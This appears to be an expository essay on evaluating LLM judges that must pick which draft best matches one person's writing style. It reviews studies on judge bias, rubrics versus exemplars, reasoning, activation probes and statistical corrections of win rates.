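When the standard is incomplete, a judge may fall back on what most people like. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found signs of this even when the standard was explicit. They began with 10,794 comparisons in which users had seen two answers to a subjective request, such as one for creative writing. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two sets of criteria, one favouring each answer. A judge then received one set and had to choose the matching answer.

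The table shows accuracy when the criteria supported the user's original choice and when they opposed it. In the last column, the researchers replaced some of the opposing criteria with ones of a kind that could favour the user's choice.

| Judge | Criteria support user's choice | Criteria oppose it | Criteria mostly oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
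| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for this task | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

Gemini's error rate rose from 4.9% to 16.7% when the criteria conflicted with the user's choice. Jia and colleagues conclude that models learn the crowd's average preferences during training and revert to them when judging.

Alternatively, the rejected answers may have had fewer real merits, so GPT-4o wrote weaker criteria for them. The trained version of Qwen3-4B had no such difficulty, which suggests that the criteria identified the right answer. But it learned from criteria that GPT-4o had written in the same way, so it may have picked up cues that an ordinary judge wouldn't notice.

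Without any criteria, the untrained Qwen3-4B picked the user's choice 59.5% of the time, so it would have been right 40.5% of the time if the rejected answer had been the target. Criteria cut that 19-point gap to about 8 points, overcoming most of the model's default preference for the user's choice.

The mixed criteria in the last column are probably closer to a real person's style, which has some popular features and some unpopular ones. The results for these criteria are harder to interpret as mistakes because the researchers assumed that every criterion counted equally. A judge that gave more weight to one of the replacements would be marked wrong even if it had considered every criterion.

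These written criteria were more explicit than exemplars. The criterion "no capitals or apostrophes" makes it clear that this feature of Tom's emails matters, whereas a judge given only the emails could treat it as carelessness and overlook it. That judge might then favour tidy writing more strongly. On the other hand, several emails with the same habits might influence a judge more than a phrase in a rubric. Swapping Tom's exemplars for Priya's would show which is true for a given judge.

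### Comparing verdicts with the judge's own scores

One way to look for hidden criteria is to check whether a judge's overall scores follow from its scores on the listed criteria. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, call this property schematic adherence. They fit a regression that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores, with interaction terms that let the effect of one criterion depend on another, as when a joke helps a draft only if the draft is short.

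The result is *R*², the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores explain. A value of 1 means that they explain all of it, and a value near 0 means that they explain almost none. It is tempting to treat the rest as the work of hidden criteria, but a judge's scores also vary at random. If the sources of variation are independent,

*R*² = *C* / (*C* + *H* + *N*)

where *C* is the variation due to the listed criteria, *H* the variation due to hidden ones, and *N* the noise. Take two invented judges:

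| | Listed criteria, *C* | Hidden criteria, *H* | Noise, *N* | *R*² | Correlation between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Judge Q | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Judge P, which applies a hidden standard every time, has the same *R*² as judge Q, which has no hidden standard but is erratic. Only repeating the same prompt distinguishes them. Dividing *R*² by the correlation between repeat runs gives the share of the repeatable variation that the listed criteria explain, which is 60% for P and 100% for Q. Feuer and colleagues ran each judgment five times to measure the noise separately. They found that low adherence was usually a larger problem than sensitivity to formatting, and they attribute the low adherence mainly to weaknesses in the benchmark's design.

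The noise is harder to measure when a program can't read the judge's output. In a pilot test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a program couldn't read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts. With a fixed output format, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

A high *R*² doesn't prove that the judge applied only the stated criteria either. A judge that penalises rudeness might lower a rude draft's scores for clarity, relevance and completeness as well as its overall score. The criterion scores would then predict the overall score closely, even though rudeness wasn't one of the criteria.

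This measure needs a list of criteria, which exemplars don't provide. An evaluator could have Ruth's drafts scored for terseness, dryness and formality, then see how well those scores predict the verdicts of a judge that saw only her emails. But a low *R*² would be ambiguous even without noise. The judge might be applying a standard that didn't come from the emails, or it might be responding to a real feature of Ruth's writing that the evaluator left off the list. Exemplars are used mainly to convey such features, so some unexplained variation could be a good sign.

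### Looking inside the judge

A judge's activations might reveal its criteria when neither its explanation nor its pattern of scores does. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about a text from a model's activations. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes to predict which of two answers people had preferred, using the activations of 50 open models as they judged each pair. On a set of pairs where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the probes did far better than the judges.

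| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, after removing length and other surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Much of the probe's success came from surface features, since the better answer in this set is usually the shorter one. But the probe still reached 68.6% without them, so the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. A judge that picks the Doomsday reply might likewise have information in its activations that the other reply is closer to Ruth.

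The advantage was largest on benchmarks where length alone predicted the human label well. It was close to zero on the others after averaging the verdicts over both orders. On two tests where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes did no better than the judges' own scores. A judge's activations therefore may not always contain a better verdict than the one it gives.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three things that a study of activations might show: that a probe can extract some information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They established the first two and left the third open. In 41 of the judges, they edited activations during judging and found that changes roughly 58% of the way through the network could reverse the verdict. Removing the direction associated with length eliminated the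 bias towards longer answers but did not change the judges' agreement with people, so removing the bias did not make the judges start using the better information.

The same distinction matters for a summary like "informal and witty". Detecting wit in a judge's activations would not show that the judge had summed Ruth up as witty, because a model that understands a joke has to represent wit somehow, and a probe could probably detect it in any capable judge. A more direct test would take the activations after the judge has read her emails but before it sees a draft, weaken whatever direction corresponds to "witty", and check whether the caricature stops winning. If it did, that would show that the summary can affect the verdict, though edited activations can behave differently from those in an ordinary run.

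Probes also detect only what researchers train them to detect. A probe for wit won't reveal that the judge also penalizes rudeness. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found that their probes were specific to the kind of data they were trained on. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually give to customers. Without that access, an office can only vary the emails and drafts and see how the verdicts change.

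## Should the judge describe the examples before deciding?

An office could ask the judge for its criteria at the start instead of working them out from its verdicts. The judge would read Ruth's emails, describe her style in writing, and only then compare the drafts.

The argument for having the judge describe the examples first is that people can read the description and correct it. If the judge writes "informal and witty", someone who knows Ruth can change that to "one quiet joke per email". A fixed description can also keep the judge from changing its criteria between pairs of drafts.

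The argument against is that anything the description leaves out may stop counting, which defeats the purpose of using examples.

The objection is strongest if the judge sees only its own description of the emails and not the emails themselves. A description of four emails contains no information about Ruth that the emails lack, so if the emails stay in the prompt, the description can help only by getting the judge to use them better. A description drawn from many more emails than the prompt contains is an exception, because it can also add information.

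### Does it help to reason first?

The judge can instead reason about the candidates before deciding, without first describing the examples. Researchers have tested this milder option much more often.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models (up to 4 billion parameters) on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. Turning on the models' "thinking" mode raised average accuracy by about 10 points for all three.

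| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| With seven worked verdicts | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| With a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% |

Almost all of the gain came from hard chat questions and the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. Ordinary chat gained one point, though it had little room to improve. On safety, where the right verdict depends on a policy, a written rubric did better than thinking.

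SAGE found more mixed results. When Feng and colleagues told judges to give a verdict without an explanation, most became less consistent. On the hard set, where one model had written all the answers, Qwen3-30B's consistency got 52% worse, while a few of the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, did as well or slightly better without explaining. Consistency here means that a judge's verdicts don't contradict each other, not that they are correct.

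Reasoning has helped less with judgments of taste. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) had three models rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches, with reasoning on and off. The reasoning contained information about the ratings but didn't bring them closer to human ratings.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on people's preferences about writing and found almost no correlation (0.08) between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. OpenAI's o3 reasoned at length and scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without reasoning. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A small model trained specifically to reason about which answer people prefer scored highest, at 81.8%, so reasoning may help a judge predict preferences after that kind of training.

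Only one of these results comes from judging a person's writing by example. In the authorship test by Cho and colleagues, asking for an explanation added two points, which could be chance.

### Why taste may be different

Reasoning about a mathematics problem gives the judge something it can check, while reasoning about a joke gives it an opinion. If the judge works out that the answer to a problem is 42, a candidate answer of 41 is wrong, however well it reads. But the judge can call a draft "dry" without testing whether it is dry in the way Ruth is. Describing the draft may also draw the judge towards features that are easy to name and away from others.

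Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who do worse on some tasks when they think aloud. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether deliberation also hurts models on six tasks where it hurts people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do worse with more reasoning when learning an artificial grammar, recognising faces or learning a concept from exemplars. That last task is close to what Ruth's judge has to do. GPT-4 classified objects about five points less accurately when Loo and colleagues made it state its rule first. All of this evidence comes from older models, and newer ones may reason about exemplars better.

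Some features of style are easy to describe, such as the number of words or whether there is a greeting, and writing them down should make the judge more accurate. Others, such as the timing of a joke or how much Ruth leaves unsaid, are harder to put into words. Reasoning should therefore help most against foils that break one of her obvious habits, and least against good imitations, which get those habits right. None of these studies tested that prediction.

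### Drawing a rubric from examples

Asking a model to "describe these emails" is the crudest way to get a rubric. Two published methods derive one more carefully from preference pairs, each with a request, a better answer and a worse one.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, developed a method known as Auto-Rubric. It works like this:

1. A model reads one pair and proposes criteria that explain why the better answer is better.
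2. A judge applies those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.
3. After every ten pairs, a program picks a core set from all the criteria so far and drops those that repeat each other.
4. When new pairs stop adding anything, the method sorts the remaining criteria under five headings.

To find repetition, the program turns each criterion into an embedding and scores a set of *n* criteria by

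*C* = ½ ln det(*I* + *V*ᵀ*V* / (*ε*²*n*))

where the columns of *V* are the embeddings, *I* is the identity matrix and *ε* is 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion scores ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the score at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion raises it to ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. "Avoids exclamation marks" would thus add almost nothing to a set that already has "no exclamation marks". The score rewards difference and ignores usefulness, so the method relies on the second step to keep out irrelevant criteria.

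The process stopped after 70 pairs. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was:

| Judge | No rubric | Five example pairs | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The comparison is too uneven to conclude that descriptions work better than examples. The rubric drew on 70 pairs, but there were only five examples. These were worked verdicts on the general quality of answers, so they contained no individual style to match.

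Checking the criteria accounts for part of the gain. Qwen3-32B scored 79.8% on one benchmark and 86.1% on another when it judged with rubrics it had written in one pass. With checked and revised rubrics, it scored 82.3% and 88.1%.

*Support Vector Rubrics* addresses a different weakness. A model that writes a rubric unaided tends to list general virtues such as clarity, which both candidates may have. This method instead shows a model both answers and asks which criterion tells them apart. A judge then compares the two answers on each criterion *i*. The result is a number *z*ᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25, made up of a full point if only one answer passes and a quarter point for whichever is better. The overall margin is

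*F* = Σ *α*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the importance of the criterion and *α*ᵢ is its relevance to the request. The method learns both from about 36,000 preference pairs. It then looks for pairs that it gets wrong or nearly wrong, has a model write plausible but worse answers to the same requests, and adds criteria that catch them. After three rounds of this, the judge uses the six most relevant criteria for each new request.

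With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was:

| Source of the rubric | RubricBench | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% | 87.0% |
| The judge, unaided | 59.0% | 78.5% |
| *Support Vector Rubrics* | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| People | 83.1% | not tested |

The 24-point gain over unaided rubrics is specific to RubricBench, which uses pairs chosen for their misleading surface features. On the other benchmarks, the learned rubrics were barely better than no rubric, and unaided rubrics lowered the judge's score by 8.5 points. Five judges on RubricBench averaged 57.3% with unaided rubrics and 57.4% with no rubric. A judge that writes its own rubric without help may therefore do no better than it would with no rubric, or may do worse.

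The learned rubrics were as accurate as the human ones, but on 27% of the pairs, one kind of rubric led to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. With the learned rubric, the judge preferred a tidy list of suggestions to the rewritten statement, because the rubric had no criterion for whether the answer did what the user asked.

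### What Ruth's emails don't provide

Ruth's emails don't come with worse alternatives, so a model can identify what they have in common but not what separates them from worse emails. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, replacing the question "what tells these two apart?" with "what makes a good response?" reduced accuracy on RubricBench by 9.3 points.

The missing weights may matter even more. Giving the six criteria equal weight reduced accuracy by 18.5 points. *JudgeProfile* (2026) also suggests that a list of features often isn't enough to determine the verdict. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of their judgments about the answers' individual attributes, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. If one draft is terser and the other drier, the choice depends on how much each trait counts, which Ruth's emails don't show.

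An office can make its own pairs by matching each of Ruth's emails with someone else's email on the same subject. Because the office knows which email Ruth wrote, it can use the propose-and-check procedure. As with counterexamples, emails by another dry writer would be more informative than gushing ones.

With only four pairs, though, a rubric could pass by naming a coincidental feature, such as "mentions something in the office". The office should set aside some of Ruth's emails and check the finished rubric on those.

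### Tests of rubrics written by models

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied such rubrics with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote rubrics for chat replies, answers to instructions, and summaries of news and medical research. Some saw only a description of the task, and others also saw a good and a bad output.

The examples made the rubrics more specific to the task, but not more like the ones people had written. On average, 78% of the models' criteria matched a human criterion without examples, and 77% did with them. This doesn't show that the examples were useless, because a criterion that people didn't list may still be a good one.

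Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", which it understands better than human rubrics. Their results give this little support. They measured how often a model gave the same score with and without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, the scores matched 69% of the time with the models' own rubrics and 71% with human ones.

There is better evidence that models interpret a shared rubric differently. When all five models scored chat replies with GPT-4o's rubric, their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 on depth but only 0.49 on humour. On medical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 for every criterion. So two judges could both read "ends on a dry joke" and disagree about which of Ruth's drafts fits that description.

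A judge may also fail to apply a rubric properly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 2026 study that predicted verdicts from the wording of rubrics alone, tested whether a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, responded to changes in the answer or the criterion. When the rubric stayed the same and another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it, the judge reversed its verdict on only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the answer stayed the same and the meaning of the criterion was reversed, the judge reversed its verdict 16.8% of the time for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

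Some of those failures may not be errors by the judge. An answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose", so the verdict should stay the same. Another small model wrote the reversed texts, and some may not have been true opposites. A stronger judge would probably do better, but the test takes little enough compute to run on any judge that uses a rubric.

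In Ruth's case, a pointwise judge would fail more drafts under "always ends on a joke" than under "often ends on a joke", whatever their quality, because "always" is harder to satisfy. In a pairwise comparison, the stricter wording applies to both drafts, so much of its effect should cancel out. But if both drafts fail the criterion, it no longer helps the judge choose between them.

Even a clear instruction may not override a judge's preferences. Orwig and Beaty instructed models to rate sketches on the originality of the idea, not on artistic quality. The models still gave the sketches average ratings of 1.8 to 2.2 out of 5, while people gave them an average of 2.95. The models also rated the more polished AI-generated images higher than people did.

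### A rubric for Ruth

A capable model that read Ruth's four emails might write this rubric:

- The email has fewer than fifteen words.
- It has no greeting, sign-off or exclamation mark.
- It gives the practical information first.
- It ends with a deadpan remark.

All four emails meet these criteria, and so does "Friday. It will be ready, if not loved." But so does this reply to Sam:

"Friday. It will be ready, which is more than can be said for you."

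This reply is fourteen words long and deadpan, but Ruth would never send it, because she jokes about rooms, invoices, printers and her own regret, never about the person she is writing to. The rubric can't distinguish the two replies, and a judge that rewards the sharper joke would pick the insult. A judge given her emails might notice the difference.

The example also shows the main advantage of a written rubric. Once the office sees the insult win, it can add "never makes fun of the reader", and the judge can apply that rule to every later draft. With exemplars alone, the office would have to find more emails and hope the judge inferred the right rule. But the office probably wouldn't have thought of the rule before seeing the insult. Shankar and colleagues, cited by Siro and colleagues, found that people often discover their criteria by looking at outputs, which they called "criteria drift".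 A rubric therefore needs revising as new drafts come in.

### Examples, a description or both?

The closest published test is in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). A judge had to predict which of two chatbot answers a particular user would prefer, based on that user's earlier choices. The judge first guessed the user's preference in each earlier pair and explained its guess. The method kept only the explanations that led to correct guesses, and a model turned them into a short description of the user. The method also selected the user's most informative choices as examples.

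The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and PRISM, a collection of conversations mostly about values and controversial subjects. The researchers kept pairs on which other judges disagreed, so accuracy was low throughout. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B.

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Description | 53.7% | 53.8% |
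| Examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Both | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The judge did better with the examples than with the description alone, which did not help. Adding the description to the examples made no difference on Chatbot Arena and may have hurt slightly on PRISM. The margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.25 on PRISM, so the gap between using the examples and using only the description is unlikely to be due to chance on either dataset.

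The result was less clear for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The description did slightly better than examples on Chatbot Arena (57.4% against 55.1%) and slightly worse on PRISM (53.7% against 54.9%). The way the model describes someone evidently matters, because when it wrote its descriptions with a prompt that the researchers had developed using the 70B model, the description alone reached 59.2% on Chatbot Arena, and the description with examples reached 61.6%.

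This result is limited evidence about Ruth's case because the examples differed from her emails in two ways. They were choices between answers, so they included losing texts and reflected users' opinions as well as their taste in style. They also came with the model's explanations of those choices, so the "examples" condition already contained some description. Still, the result supports keeping Ruth's emails in the prompt and adding any description alongside them.

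A direct test would give one judge the same pairs, each with an email by Ruth and a foil, under three conditions: with examples, with a rubric drawn from those examples, and with both. Nobody appears to have published such a test for one person's writing.

The model should write the rubric before it sees the test pairs, and the exemplars should not appear among the candidates. Some foils should satisfy the rubric completely, as the insult to Sam does. The rubric is little help on those pairs, so any advantage from using the exemplars comes from something the rubric leaves out.

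| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Exemplars beat the rubric | The rubric leaves out something useful |
| Both together beat exemplars alone | The rubric helps the judge use the exemplars |
| Both together do no better than the rubric, and worse than exemplars | The judge follows the rubric and neglects the exemplars |

The last result would be direct evidence for the worry that a judge grades against its own summary.

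The test needs a fair number of pairs, because the conditions will agree on most of them. Suppose the judge is right on 170 of 200 pairs with exemplars, on 160 with the rubric, and on 145 with both. Then it is right on 25 pairs only with the exemplars and on 15 only with the rubric. Two equally accurate conditions would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so 200 pairs would not be enough to confirm a five-point difference.

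## How should a judge be tested before its verdicts are used?

Before an office lets a judge choose between drafts for Ruth, it can have the judge choose between emails whose writers the office already knows. This shows whether the judge uses her reference emails at all and gives the office an accuracy figure for correcting later win rates.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the office has several hundred of Ruth's emails.

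1. Divide the emails into five exemplars, about 50 for adjusting the prompt, and 200 for the test.
2. Pair each test email with a foil on the same subject.
3. Run the judge on every pair with the exemplars in the prompt, in both orders, and count how often it picks Ruth's email.
4. Run the same pairs without exemplars, asking which email is better written.
5. Run them again with exemplars by the foil's writer.
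6. If the judge passes, use it on the software's drafts with the same model and prompt.

The division in step 1 matters because a prompt can become fitted to the emails used to adjust it. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) treats even informal changes, such as rewording the prompt after looking at a few mistakes, as a form of cheating if the same items are then used to measure the judge's error.

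The drafting software shouldn't see the test emails either. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, had models imitate 81 people and first scored the imitations against the same samples the models had been given. When the researchers kept one sample back for scoring, the models' advantage over people who had edited a draft by hand fell from 1.18 standard deviations to 1.02.

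The three runs need to be read together. The table shows invented results for pairs of emails, one by Ruth and one by her tidy colleague Priya. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge picks Ruth's email.

| Ruth's exemplars | No exemplars | Priya's exemplars | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 52% | 14% | The judge uses the exemplars |
| 88% | 88% | 86% | It ignores them and likes something else about Ruth's emails |
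| 88% | 87% | 15% | It uses them, but already preferred Ruth's emails |
| 60% | 20% | 5% | It uses them, but has a strong preference for Priya's style |
| 51% | 50% | 49% | It can't tell the two apart |

When accuracy is unchanged without exemplars, as in the second and third rows, the swapped run shows whether the judge uses them at all.

### Correcting the win rate

Now suppose programs X and Y draft replies to the same messages, and the judge picks X's draft 60% of the time. Let *w* be the share of messages for which X's draft really is closer to Ruth's style. Let *c* be the judge's accuracy, and assume that it is the same whichever draft is closer. The judge picks X when X is closer and the judge is right, and also when Y is closer and the judge is wrong:

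observed = *cw* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*)

Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (observed + *c* − 1) / (2*c* − 1)

With *c* = 0.80, this is 0.40 / 0.60, or 66.7%. The judge's mistakes had pulled the win rate towards 50%.

The formula is a special case of one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model judges. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% confidence intervals around uncorrected results almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

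The corrected figure is less certain than the observed one, because dividing by 2*c* − 1 magnifies any error. If the office has *n* comparisons and measured *c* on *m* test pairs, the standard error of *w* is approximately

√[observed(1 − observed)/*n* + (1 − 2*w*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*] / (2*c* − 1)

The table assumes that *w* is 66.7%. The third column gives the 95% margin of error with 400 comparisons and 200 test pairs. The last column gives the number of comparisons that would be needed for a margin of 5 points if the office knew *c* exactly.

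| Judge's accuracy | Observed win rate | Margin of error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65.0% | ±5 points | 430 |
| 90% | 63.3% | ±6 points | 560 |
| 80% | 60.0% | ±9 points | 1,020 |
| 70% | 56.7% | ±13 points | 2,360 |
| 60% | 53.3% | ±27 points | 9,560 |
| 55% | 51.7% | ±54 points | 38,400 |

A judge that is right 55% of the time is therefore nearly useless for this purpose. Judging more drafts also can't make up for a small accuracy test. With an 80% accurate judge and unlimited comparisons, 200 test pairs would still leave a margin of about 3 points, and 50 would leave about 6. The calculation counts each message once because judging the same two drafts again adds little new information.

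An office that only wants to know which program is better can skip the correction if the judge's errors are symmetric. Such errors shrink a lead but can't reverse it, and 60% of 400 comparisons is already clearly above half.

### When the errors favour one program

The assumption of symmetric errors is often the weak point. Let *c*ₓ be the judge's accuracy when X's draft is closer and *c*ᵧ its accuracy when Y's is. The correction becomes

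*w* = (observed + *c*ᵧ − 1) / (*c*ₓ + *c*ᵧ − 1)

Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when X is closer and 70% of the time when Y is closer. If it picks X in 60% of comparisons, the share in which X is actually closer is *w* = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%, so the programs are equally good. Correcting the win rate using only the judge's average accuracy of 80% would give 66.7% for X.

A test on emails by Ruth and her colleagues can't reveal this problem, because neither program wrote any of the emails. In the steering study by Tran and colleagues, for example, the judge preferred the steered Reddit posts more often than people did (71.2% against 61.6%). If the judge were 80% accurate, the symmetric correction would raise its figure to 85%, further from the human one. The judge may not have been biased, but if it was, the correction would have made the result worse.

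*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where a correction made a judge's estimate worse. Judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions for which the correct answers were known. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, one of the judges, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

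The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's *J*, the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. *J* equals 2*c* − 1 when the errors are symmetric. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so one set of error rates couldn't describe both. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

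Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's overall figure without a separate accuracy test. People judge a random sample of the real comparisons, and the method adds the difference between their figure and the judge's on that sample to the judge's overall figure. Suppose the judge picks X in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. On a random 50 of them, people pick X 54% of the time and the judge picks it 62%. The simplest estimate is 60 + (54 − 62), or 52%. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human choices poorly. In Fiedler's biology example, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

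How much the judge adds depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its verdicts and people's. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined data are worth as

*N*ₑ = *L* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *L*/*N*))

where *L* is the number of human labels and *N* the total number of comparisons. With 50 labels, 1,000 comparisons and *ρ*² = 0.4, the result is about 81. In other words, the judge has saved the office 31 human verdicts. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and advises against using a judge at all if *ρ*² is below 0.2.

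The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges, one judge's yes-or-no verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with people's, yet it produced false differences between equal systems about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A judge can agree with people on most verdicts and still make nearly all its errors in the same direction.

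Correlation can also mislead, because a judge that marks everything too harshly can still have scores that correlate strongly with people's. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges that graded answers against a key. The scores of 36 judges correlated strongly with people's, but only 27 of those also matched people's actual scores about as well as people matched each other's.

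Human labels may sometimes be more useful without the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared using a fixed number of labels to measure and correct for the judge's errors with using them to estimate the win rate directly. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the direct estimate was more precise than the corrected one for all seven judges they tried. By their formula, a judge with symmetric errors must be at least 85% accurate before the corrected estimate can be more precise. This limit doesn't apply to labels that need no human annotation, such as the known authorship of Ruth's emails, or to prediction-powered inference, which uses the labels for both purposes.

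### Foils that resemble the real drafts

An accuracy figure is useful only if the test pairs are like the pairs the judge will face. Cho and colleagues' judge, for example, was far more accurate on pairs that included other people's texts than on pairs that included good imitations.

Adding machine-written foils helps, but ordinary ones may be too easy to reject. Gupta and Ishihara found that reviews by four of their six models formed clusters clearly separate from human writing. A judge could therefore pick Ruth's email over a machine-written foil by noticing which one a machine wrote, which won't help it choose between two machine-written drafts.

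Both candidates in some test pairs should therefore come from the same model. One option is to pair a draft the software wrote from Ruth's emails with one it wrote from Priya's. But the first draft isn't certain to be closer to Ruth's own writing. *PersonalBench* (2026) used an authorship embedding to test imitations of 50 authors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the embedding scored 0.918 at grouping imitations of the same author, but only 0.632 at matching them to the author's real writing. The models had given each author a recognisable style that was often not the author's own. If a judge disagrees with the label on such a pair, the label may be wrong.

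A safer method is to take a draft that people who know Ruth have approved, then have the model make a copy of it worse in one specific way.

| Right answer | Foil | What frequent mistakes suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's email | An email by an equally terse colleague | The judge recognises terseness but not Ruth |
| Approved draft | The same draft with a warm closing line | The judge's own taste outweighs her emails |
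| Approved draft | A near miss, such as a joke at the reader's expense | The judge misses a limit that her emails suggest |
| Approved draft | An exaggerated version with three jokes | The judge rewards more of a trait without limit |

If the model is steered, the office can make exaggerated foils by increasing the steering strength until people who know Ruth call the result a parody. These foils are particularly important if the office will use the judge to choose the strength, because a judge that gives exaggerated text higher scores would keep selecting stronger steering.

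The office should report accuracy for each kind of foil, because an average depends on how many of each it included. If the judge is right 95% of the time against colleagues and 65% against near misses, correcting an observed win rate of 60% for the judge's errors gives 61% with the first figure and 83% with the second. The office then has to decide which foils the real drafts resemble more, or admit that it doesn't know how large X's lead is. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, similarly checks its judges against human reviewers separately for human-written and model-written solutions.

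### When the yardsticks disagree

People's approval of the drafts used in the test may disagree with other measures. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people writing texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote some texts alone and edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for others. They rated the edited drafts just as true to their own style as the texts they wrote alone, but an authorship embedding placed the edited drafts closer to the model's writing than to the person's unassisted writing. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.244).

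Baumler and colleagues suggest that the writers may not have noticed traces of the model, or that the embedding may have responded to features the writers didn't consider part of their style. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the edited drafts, because it used only two unassisted texts per writer, and those were for different tasks.

Maier and colleagues reproduced the correlation, then gave newer models one of each person's unassisted texts to imitate. They measured how similar the imitations were to that person's other unassisted text, and how well a classifier using the same embedding could tell each kind of text from human writing. A classifier score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

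| Text | Similarity to the person's other text | Detection as AI |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini draft | 0.498 | 0.999 |
| Draft edited by the person | 0.546 | 0.971 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.952 |
| Imitation by GPT-5.5 | 0.649 | 0.931 |
| Unassisted text by the same person | 0.701 | not applicable |

By this measure, the imitations were closer to the person's writing than the drafts the person had edited, but a classifier could still detect them easily. A text can therefore be close to Ruth's style and yet recognisably machine-written, even according to a single embedding. The detection scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because Maier and colleagues found that the classifier identified GPT-5.5's texts mostly by their length.

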